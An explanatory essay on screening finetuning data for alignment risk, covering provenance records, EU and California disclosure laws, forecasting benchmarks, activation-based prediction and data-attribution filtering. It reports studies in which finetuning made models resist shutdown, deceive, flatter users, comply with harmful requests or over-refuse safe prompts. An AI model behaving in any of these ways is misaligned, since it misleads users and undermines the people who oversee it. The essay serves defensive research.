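After the audit, only about 30% of the datasets still had no identifiable license. Much of the missing information was therefore already available in a paper or on another page.

The figures in the last column include datasets for which the site listed no license although their creators had restricted commercial use. On GitHub, such gaps make up about two-thirds of the cases. But many listings were wrong. Hugging Face listed 122 of the 432 datasets that the audit found were licensed only for noncommercial or academic use as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a license for the code for a license for the data. They also counted OpenAI's terms of use as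 a noncommercial license, which some people dispute, and a different classification would change the totals.

A license is one of the easiest facts about a dataset to check, yet the sites often had the wrong license or no entry. A reviewer has little reason to put more trust in unverified statements about prompts and filters, even though a wrong license does not itself make a model misaligned. Licensing may be unusually confusing, though, and licensing practices have improved. Before 2022, roughly 50–80% of new datasets came without a license, compared with 12% in 2023.

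Developers also lose track of a dataset's original sources when they combine datasets into collections and others combine those collections, because each tends to cite only the previous step. Volunteers for the audit had to read about 500 papers to recover the original sources. The team's remedy is the Data Provenance Card, a structured file that software generates from the audit's records. It lists sources, creators, licenses, languages and tasks. Developers who merge two datasets can join their cards, which is much harder with datasheets written for people to read. The software company could attach the card for its public collection to its own record.

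### Why a complete record does not make data safe

Finetuning on Dolly or Alpaca weakened refusals in several experiments, though both datasets are in the audit and their origins are well known. A developer could have confirmed the source, license and hash of either dataset and still ended up with a model that refused fewer harmful requests.

Researchers who study misalignment usually have better records of their data's origin than any customer does. Bakman and colleagues knew exactly where their wildlife examples came from, but the models finetuned on them still gave bad advice about people's privacy. A complete record of the data's origin could not have shown them how the models would apply that data to other subjects.

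The NSA and its partners suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free of "known compromised data." A supplier can honestly certify this of a dataset that causes context confusion, because nobody has tampered with it and nobody knows of a problem. The agencies also caution that signed metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true.

A record of a dataset's origin helps a reviewer decide where to look. If it shows that the data came from a modified teacher model with the same base model as the student, the reviewer has a reason to test the student for the teacher's traits. If it shows that one company supplied half the rows, the reviewer can read that half separately.

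### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that enforcement of these rules would begin in August 2026, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) confirmed that the Commission's powers had taken effect.

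The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to include data from every stage of training, including alignment and finetuning. A provider that trained on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the market and describe it otherwise. This part of the template also mentions AI feedback during reinforcement learning, so it seems to include a teacher model that only scores the student's answers.

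The summary contains much less detail than the software company's record. Providers do not have to publish prompts, hashes or the exact mix of sources. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that they used. A finetuning dataset will rarely reach 3% when the summary also covers pretraining text, so a general description will usually be enough. If the provider publishes a separate summary for a finetuned version, that summary can be limited to the added data, so even a small dataset may exceed 3%.

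Most companies that finetune someone else's model do not have to provide a training-data summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become providers, and so subject to this requirement, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields notes that if they cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

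The software company would be nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights and three passes through 10,000 rows of 500 tokens each, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10,000 × 500) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The lower limit is about 3.3 × 10²², or 46,000 times as much. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The template's section on user data also excludes customer data used to finetune a model for a specific purpose. So for an ordinary customer job, neither the customer nor the provider seems to have to publish anything about the file.

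California's AB 2013 applies to more of these companies. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data. In AGORA's copy of *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the definition of training includes finetuning. Someone who finetunes an existing system also counts as a developer if the change materially affects how it works or performs. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, also read the law as covering companies that finetune models. Conventus Law points out that the law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. The software company would therefore probably have to publish a summary if it opened its assistant to Californians.

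| | EU training summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Finetuning data | Included | Included |
| Companies that finetune another company's model | Only above a third of its training compute | If the change is material and the system is for public use |
| Model-written data | Name or description of the generating model | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
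| Prompts and hashes | Not required | Not required |

The California summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, any cleaning or processing, and when the data was collected. But developers can keep their answers general. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups data from all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. Such broad categories would not help anyone decide whether a particular teacher model had passed on a trait.

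The law remains in effect, but xAI has sued to block it. A federal judge refused a temporary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28.

### Cost, secrecy and false statements

Record-keeping takes work, and sometimes the information is already gone. A different California bill would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information needed to do this often does not exist and that developers have no realistic way to obtain it.

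This objection is strong for reconstructing the history of billions of web pages, but much weaker for a finetuning dataset that a company is assembling now. A script can save the model version, instructions and filter settings as it generates each answer, and computing a hash takes seconds. Records take much more work to compile later, as the volunteers who read 500 papers found. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the European Commission lets providers leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

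Companies also want to keep their data secret from competitors. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). It argues that California's training data law, AB 2013, unconstitutionally forces it to give up trade secrets. Popular AI reports that xAI also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

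California replies that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The trial judge was also unpersuaded and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. The Center for AI and Digital Policy reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argues in a brief supporting the law, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that people need such information to make informed choices about AI. But xAI's worry has some basis, since the law has no exemption for trade secrets and does not define how much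 detail is enough. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

Safety review does not require the full record to be public, so much of this conflict is avoidable. A company can combine its record R with a long random string s and publish only the hash H(s, R). The random string stops outsiders from testing guesses about the record against the hash. If a model later misbehaves, the company can show s and R to a regulator or auditor, who can compute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the record since the hash was published.

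False declarations are harder to deal with, because a signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. In Europe, providers must report in good faith, and those who break the rules on summaries can be fined up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. California's AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and enforcement would probably rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law.

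Buyers can check some claims themselves by asking a supplier for the billing records of the model it claims to have used, or by sending a sample of the prompts to that model and comparing the answers. Signed statements also make it easier to hold a supplier responsible for a lie discovered later. None of this helps much with honest mistakes, because a supplier who believes that people wrote its data will sign a statement saying so, even if half of those people used a chatbot.

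## Can a reviewer predict the result by reading the whole dataset?

Reading rows together can reveal patterns that checking each row separately misses. But a reviewer who reads only a sample can miss a rare pattern, and even a reviewer who reads every row may not know how a model will respond to it.

### What a sample misses

Suppose 10 of 1,000 rows share a flaw and a reviewer reads 150 rows at random. Each flawed row has an 85% chance of staying outside the sample, so the chance that all ten do is roughly 0.85¹⁰, or 0.197. The exact figure is slightly lower. Once one flawed row takes one of the 850 unread places, only 849 of the remaining 999 places are unread, and so on:

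(850/1000) × (849/999) × … × (841/991) ≈ 0.195

A reviewer who reads a sample of 150 rows will miss a flaw that appears in ten rows of the dataset about one time in five. Cutting that risk to 5% would require reading about 260 rows. If the flaw were in 100 rows, a reviewer who read 150 would almost never miss it.

A reviewer who sees a flawed row may still not notice a pattern. In the example with ten flawed rows, the reviewer has about a 35% chance of seeing exactly one, which looks like an accident, and only a 46% chance of seeing at least two. Software can search all 1,000 rows instantly once someone knows what to search for.

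### How well experts predict

Experts find the effects of training hard to predict even when they can read the whole dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets of about 150 rows each. Training on each dataset caused at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Participants saw ten rows, could open the rest, and guessed which behavior the dataset would cause.

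In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behavior that the dataset caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviors. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the same datasets, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 67% of the datasets caused.

The participants typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and opened extra rows in only 35% of trials, so a slower review might do better. Ye and colleagues also chose datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. Still, the participants were specialists who, unlike a reviewer at a finetuning service, knew that something was wrong and had a list of eight possible answers.

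### Auditing the content

A longer audit can find a lot. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers had used to train more than 200 models. The dataset contains pairs of model responses and records which one a crowdworker chose. In the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, then compared the two they got. Training on these choices teaches a model to give responses like the preferred ones.

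The team read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labeled about 4,200 more, a tenth of the harmless part. Only 11.8% of the preferred responses were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

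A sample of 4,200 is large enough for categories this common, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The labels are less certain because only one person judged each conversation.

The automated part of the audit counted 50 words for groups of people and found an imbalance that no single row could show. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, among attempts to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part.

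Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models to see whether this affected their behavior. GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of unsafe prompts when trained on the helpful part alone and 61% when trained on the full dataset. Its refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 0.1% to 34%. The model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people.

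Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 words lowered refusals of safe prompts to 23%, but refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%. The same removal slightly raised refusals of safe prompts in another model, Pythia 2.8B. The imbalance therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. The refusal counts are rough, because they relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a confused model also produces.

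The audit identified a plausible cause for a known problem. Other researchers had already reported that models trained on this kind of data refuse too much, so the team knew what to look for. The audit doesn't answer the harder question of whether someone reading the same data before any training would have predicted the refusals.

### Statistics that go with weaker safeguards

Statistics computed over every row avoid the sampling problem. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for dataset features that correlate with weaker safeguards after training. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, legal questions, cybersecurity, electrical engineering, and two collections of openly harmful answers. They measured how often adversarial prompts made each model produce harmful content.

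The attacks succeeded more often when the training responses were longer (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means that both measures put the datasets in the same order). They also succeeded more often when the prompts (0.71) and responses (0.70) were more toxic, and less often when the wording of the responses was more varied (−0.71). If these correlations held in general, a provider could compute a rough risk score for any file within seconds.

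The evidence for these correlations is weak, though. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the two harmful datasets. For the other four datasets, the rates were between 20.0% and 21.7%. The results are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, in which case the gap between the highest and lowest of those four would be little more than one prompt on average. The correlations therefore depend heavily on the two harmful datasets, which an ordinary moderation classifier should be able to flag.

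The reported significance is also overstated. The p-value for response length is 0.0009, which is consistent with counting all 18 combinations of six datasets and three attack methods as independent results. But results from three attacks on the same finetuned model are not independent. With six data points, the same correlation would have a p-value of roughly 0.1. Pandey and colleagues also tested 13 statistics, which makes a chance finding more likely.

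### Turning review into a forecast

The most thorough test of prediction is *Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. A forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, and gives the probability that finetuning the model on the dataset will make that failure clearly more common. The team then trains the model and checks whether it did.

The benchmark contains more than 5,000 of these questions, built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets contain answers with one deliberate failure, such as business advice that flatters the user. Six contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections, DOLCI and UltraChat, with flawed rows making up from none to half of the data.

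The team measures a failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea. The model answers each question 20 times before finetuning and 20 times after. Let p₀ and p₁ be the average shares of misaligned answers before and after.

The failure counts as having emerged only if the increase passes two tests. It must be consistent enough across the 200 questions to be statistically significant (p < 0.05), and it must be larger than the change that harmless finetuning causes in the same model:

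p₁ − p₀ > μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the change after finetuning on the six sets of correct answers. The team sets K separately for each model so that harmless data exceeds the threshold at most about 5% of the time. If harmless finetuning raised sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K were 2, an increase would have to exceed 1.3 points to count as a failure. Without this second test, an increase of half a point could.

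### Why asking a frontier model is not enough

The simplest forecaster is a frontier model that is given 100 rows and outputs the probability that the failure will emerge. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Prompted frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast how they would change scored 0.448, which is worse than guessing.

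Two of the forecasters made slightly worse forecasts when shown up to 350 rows than when shown 100. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out what the rows will do to a model, which a larger sample doesn't solve.

These scores are lower than the 86% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in the study by Ye and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues told the model that each dataset caused at least one of eight behaviors, so it only had to pick one. Here, the model had to judge whether a named failure would emerge at all, and in 78% of the test cases the failure did not emerge.

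Forecasters did better when they also saw how weaker models had changed after finetuning on the same dataset, with AUROC rising from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. A provider could use this by first training a small model on the customer's file, but it would have to pay for the extra training run.

### Four signals and a formula

The team's own method needs no training run on the new dataset. It combines four signals:

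| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (α) | How often this failure emerged in earlier finetuning runs | +0.96 |
| Targeted push (γ) | How coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure | −0.50 |
| Broad push (B) | The dataset's highest γ for any failure | +2.40 |
| Starting rate (b) | How often the model picks the misaligned answer before finetuning | −0.19 |

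Only γ and B require reading the data. GPT-5 audits the dataset with tools for sampling, searching and counting rows. It usually samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows, so it can miss a rare pattern, as a person can, unless a search finds it. It then writes a report of up to 200 words on the harmful patterns and how common they are. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the rows and scores how strongly the data pushes toward each failure. The team averages five such scores.

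Logistic regression, a standard way to turn several measurements into a probability, combines the signals:

x = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each signal enters the formula as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. If all four are average, x is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 48%.

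B is the highest of a dataset's γ scores, so the two almost always rise together, and the negative weight on γ corrects for this overlap. It does not mean that a targeted push makes a dataset safer. The forecasts are no worse without γ.

The team fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with nine datasets it had not used for fitting. The method reached an AUROC of 0.801, higher than any other forecaster in the study. Its balanced accuracy was 69.7% on a test set in which the failure emerged in exactly half of the cases.

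This is better than guessing, but a provider that rejected files on this basis would make many mistakes. The failure emerged in about 22% of the original test cases. If the method is equally accurate on cases that fail and cases that don't, then among 1,000 cases with the same failure rate it would catch 153 of 220 failures and raise 236 false alarms, so about six in ten warnings would be wrong.

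### How much comes from reading the data

Some of the method's success doesn't depend on the dataset. Predicting from the base rate alone scored 0.713, higher than any prompted frontier model, because some failures emerge more often than others. A version that used only the base rate and the model's starting rate scored 0.736.

But a reviewer usually wants to know which datasets are likely to cause a particular failure, and the base rate for that failure is the same for every dataset. When Chen and colleagues compared cases with the same failure mode, the base rate did no better than guessing. The version of the method that ignored the data scored 0.700 on this comparison, and the full method scored 0.792, so reading the rows helped.

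Reading the dataset did not help predict which models it would affect or which failures it would cause; AUROC was 0.841 with or without reading. The team describes the method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. This limitation is serious for a provider that finetunes many different models.

The exact score is also uncertain, because the 426 test questions come from only 27 finetuned models, and questions about the same model are not independent. Across 200 other random splits of the models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The test models, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, are also much weaker than the frontier models that developers train now.

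### Using forecasts to remove rows

Chen and colleagues built a filter that uses forecasts to repair a dataset. It first forecasts every failure. If any forecast is above the level for harmless data, a classifier reads each row along with the forecast and its reasons, and drops the rows that show the predicted behavior. The process repeats until no forecast is above that level.

They first tried the classifier on a mixture whose contents they knew: 500 harmless rows, 250 rows of flattering business advice and 250 rows of deliberately weak coding help. The classifier found 2% of the weak coding answers without the forecast and 21% with it. A more neutral prompt without the forecast found 9%, so wording explains part of the gap. Even the best version missed almost four in five of these rows, which is consistent with weak answers looking ordinary on their own.

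The more realistic test used 1,000 UltraChat rows that had all passed content moderation. The filter removed 244 of them. To check whether it mattered which rows went, the team also removed 244 rows at random. The table shows how much finetuning raised misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes, in percentage points:

| Model | All 1,000 rows | 244 rows removed by the filter | 244 rows removed at random |
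|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter reduced misalignment in the first three models, but only the reduction in Qwen3.5-4B was substantial. In GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than the filter. Random removal also doubled the misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B for no obvious reason, so differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the filter.

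The filter worked better when the data contained more harmful material. When 10% of the rows were flattering business advice, it cut the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron. Ordinary UltraChat data may contain too little harmful material for a filter to make much difference.

Picking an answer from a list is also different from behaving well in a conversation, so the team tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which another model holds long conversations with the tested model and a judge scores how concerning the tested model's behavior is, from 1 to 10. Finetuning on all the rows raised the score by 0.13 and on the filtered rows by 0.09, with overlapping error bars.

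Those error bars were also too narrow because they were calculated as if the 1,500 conversations were independent, when many tested the same failure mode. The corrected plausible range for the filtered model ran from a decrease of 0.20 to an increase of 0.40. In conversations of up to ten turns, the filtered model scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one. There is no good evidence yet that the filter improves behavior in conversation.

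All of these results come from supervised finetuning on datasets of 1,000 rows. Nobody has shown that the method works on much larger datasets or with reinforcement learning. Each forecast also concerns a failure that someone has already named, so a new kind of misbehavior could go unnoticed.

### Reading the model's response to the data

Instead of judging the text, a reviewer with access to a model's internal activity can look at how the model responds to the data before any training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run each training row through the untrained model and record its internal representation at the last token. They average these over the n rows:

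m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They then ask the untrained model test questions and add this average to its internal activity a as it answers:

new activity = a + c · m

The number c sets the strength of the push. If the model starts to favor pandas, for example, the method predicts that finetuning on the data will have the same effect. The method is similar to using a steering vector, but the vector comes directly from the training data.

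The team tried this on datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the preferred thing. People and language models had screened the rows to remove any reference to it. When GPT-4o judged the text, it predicted no bias in any of the four datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite:

| Target | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
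| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The method predicted a modest increase for Reagan, but the model ended up naming him almost every time. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly disappeared. Two good predictions out of four are encouraging for data in which a reader would find nothing, but they don't make the method reliable.

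The comparison also favors the method because Wang and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. A reviewer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value is best, and the prediction varies with c. In one Reagan test with 128 rows, the prediction was 18.2% when c was 1, 20.0% when it was 2, and 11.6% when it was 3.

The safety predictions were also mixed. Before finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of the test prompts. The method correctly predicted that this rate would rise for all four datasets, two of ordinary instructions and two of code. But it predicted the smallest increases for the two code datasets, which raised the rate most.

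The method's main attraction is that it takes less computing time than finetuning. For the panda dataset on Qwen3-14B, it took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for finetuning. Customers cannot use it on a closed model, because they cannot see the model's internal activity, but the company that hosts the model could.

### How much the data can settle

Bakman and colleagues argue that a model's alignment is hard to predict from inspecting its training data alone. Their argument rests on context confusion, which depends on similarities inside the model that someone reading the data can't see. They did not ask anyone to try making predictions.

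The forecasting results show that reading a dataset helps to predict which failures will emerge, but results from the same benchmark suggest a limit. When Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in outcomes, the failure mode accounted for 8%, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise. So even a perfect understanding of the data would have left more than half of the variation unexplained.

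Context confusion may be especially hard for their method to predict. The forecast depends most on B, the dataset's strongest push toward misbehavior of any kind, and an auditor would probably give sensible advice about wildlife recordings a low score. Bakman and colleagues also found that the internal features behind misaligned answers were almost unrelated across their three subjects, whereas earlier research on emergent misalignment found very similar features across datasets. A signal for general misbehavior is therefore better suited to emergent misalignment.

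White-box methods could in principle do better here, because the similarity between two subjects exists inside the model. But Wang and colleagues did not test context confusion, and their method still needs someone to choose the right test questions, so a reviewer who doesn't think to ask about recordings in people's homes will get no warning about them.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) presents another approach, which predicts how finetuning will change a model's broad values. The paper cites research in which training on a variety of beneficial values made models more sycophantic. A reader who approved of those values could easily miss this effect.

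For now, a provider could reasonably use forecasts to decide which datasets to test first and which failures to test for. A forecast of low risk is not a good enough reason to skip the tests.

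## Can the examples responsible be found and removed?

If finetuning has made a model worse, one way to try to repair it is to find the examples responsible, remove them and retrain. Estimating which examples caused a behavior is called data attribution. It has helped with at least one commercial model. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

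Removal works best when a limited set of rows is responsible. Several experiments suggest that for many behaviors there is no such set.

### Estimating the effect of one row

To estimate whether a row strengthens a behavior, researchers start with an example of that behavior, such as a harmful request with a harmful answer. Call this the target, t. As before, one training step on row z changes the weights θ by −η · g(z, θ), where η is the step size and g is called the gradient. For a small step, the loss on the target falls by about

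η × [g(z, θ) · g(t, θ)].

The part in brackets is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. If the total is positive, training on z makes the target answer more likely.

Imagine a model with only two weights, a target with g(t) = (1, 2), and a step size of 0.01:

| Row | g(z) | Dot product | Change in the target's loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
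| A | (2, 1) | 4 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| B | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1, −2) | −3 | +0.03 | −0.60 |
| D | (6, 0) | 6 | −0.06 | 0.45 |

Row A lowers the loss by 0.04, which makes the target answer about 4% more likely. Row D has a larger effect, but only because its update is so long. Many researchers therefore divide the dot product by the lengths of both lists. The result, cosine similarity, measures direction alone and ranks A above D.

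The formula covers one small step from one set of weights. Influence functions estimate how the finished model would differ without the row. They also correct for how the gradients change as the weights move, which takes far more computing. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, this correction gave only slightly better results than cosine similarity.

Representation matching compares the model's internal representations rather than weight updates. A training example scores high if the model represents it similarly to the target.

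None of these methods needs a list of harm categories, but someone still has to supply an example of the behavior.

### Harmless-looking rows that weaken refusals

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson used both kinds of matching to study why finetuning on Alpaca and Dolly weakens refusals. They left out rows with openly harmful content, ranked the rest, and finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on small sets of equal size. They then tested each model on 520 harmful requests.

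After training on random Alpaca rows, the model gave fully harmful answers 13.0% of the time. The rate was 66.5% after training on the rows that gradient matching ranked highest, and 3.8% after training on those it ranked lowest. The model's gradients therefore showed differences between rows that a moderation classifier would not be expected to flag.

As a diagnostic, though, the method is sensitive to how rows are scored. When He and colleagues compared rows only with harmful answers, the Dolly ranking was backward. Finetuning on the highest-ranked rows led to harmful answers 4.9% of the time, against 47.9% for the lowest-ranked. Subtracting each row's similarity to safe answers fixed the order. Even then, a low score is weak evidence that a row is safe, because the lowest-ranked Dolly rows led to more harmful answers than random ones did (17.5% against 8.2%), although the results varied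 a lot between runs.

### Attribution compared with moderation classifiers

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid unsafe rows among about 41,600 ordinary ones from UltraChat, using 97 from the ToxicChat dataset in one test and 65 from XSTest-Response in another. A moderation model flagged fewer than 200 suspicious rows, people checked them, and the confirmed ones served as the target for attribution.

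The table shows how well each method found the unsafe rows, measured by AUPRC. Guessing would score about 0.002.

| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 0.825 |
| WildGuard | 0.445 | 0.859 |
| Attribution with Llama-3-8B | 0.520 | 0.741 |

Attribution did best on ToxicChat but performed worse than two classifiers on XSTest-Response, where the harm is more explicit and closer to the classifiers' training data. The two approaches can be combined, and here attribution started from a classifier's flags.

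Pan and colleagues then removed the 100 rows that each method ranked highest and retrained. On the XSTest prompts, Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 50% to 5% with attribution and to 15% with WildGuard. On the ToxicChat prompts, it fell from 93.3% to 86.7% with attribution and to 90.0% with WildGuard. The methods differed by two of the 20 XSTest prompts and one of the 30 ToxicChat prompts.

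A more important number is 66.7%, the rate on ToxicChat prompts after training on the ordinary UltraChat rows alone. Removing the hidden rows could not fix this, because either the ordinary rows weakened the model's refusals or the model rarely refused to begin with.

Attribution has a clearer advantage where moderation has no suitable category. In another experiment, the team added 150 gender-biased rows to 10,000 short biographies labeled with occupations. Of the 100 rows that attribution with Llama ranked highest, 61 were biased. The model had recognized male physicians more often than female ones by 16 percentage points. Removing those 100 rows reduced the gap only to 14 points, compared with 4 in a model that never saw the biased rows. The 89 remaining biased rows were apparently enough to sustain most of the effect.

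### Tracing a behavior through internal activity

A probe can reduce the computation needed for attribution. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The model began complying with some harmful requests after training on 378,000 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected response.

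For each of many such prompts, they averaged the model's internal activity over a response generated after this training and subtracted the average for one generated before it. The mean of these differences gave them a direction for the fault. They calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair, accepted response minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that direction.

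Many of the top pairs appeared to have their labels the wrong way round, with the harmful answer marked as accepted. The team tried three repairs:

| Repair | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The 84% reduction was possible only because the dataset recorded which model produced each response. The repair based on this provenance record may also have removed more data than the filter did.

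Once the probe existed, using it to score the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge model. The probe also gave the largest reduction overall, although the other two methods did better when the team removed only a few pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri knew which fault they were tracing. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find unwanted behaviors before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the accepted and rejected responses in Dolci's preference data, then grouped related features. If a group was more active in accepted responses, they predicted that training would strengthen it.

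The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how Llama-3.1-8B changed for general features, and 58% for behavior tied to one kind of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, where context confusion causes harm.

The analysis found that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests. It also found rarer patterns, such as flattering replies to speculative physics questions and made-up web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Tracing tools that start from a known bad answer, such as the one Murray and colleagues built for Tülu 3, would find these patterns only after someone had noticed the problem.

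The patterns were not easy to remove even after they were found. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies on four of the rarer behaviors, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Another of the four was a type of objectionable fan fiction, and training still strengthened it somewhat after they deleted the matching examples. They suspect related examples elsewhere in the data had the same effect.

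### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues made gradient matching fast enough for large datasets by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 took about an hour on eight high-end chips. They removed the 20% most similar to a set of unsafe responses, finetuned four models on the rest, and measured how often an automated attack got harmful answers:

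| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by the method of He and colleagues | 20% removed by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

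The new method did best in every model, and scores on most ability tests barely changed. Removing a random 20% of the data accounts for about two of the 4.7 points gained on Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison with random removal matters most for that model.

This is good evidence that gradients contain information about safety that the text does not show, but weaker evidence that a few examples were responsible. The filter deleted about 188,000 examples, and the attack still succeeded at least 30% of the time in the three smaller models.

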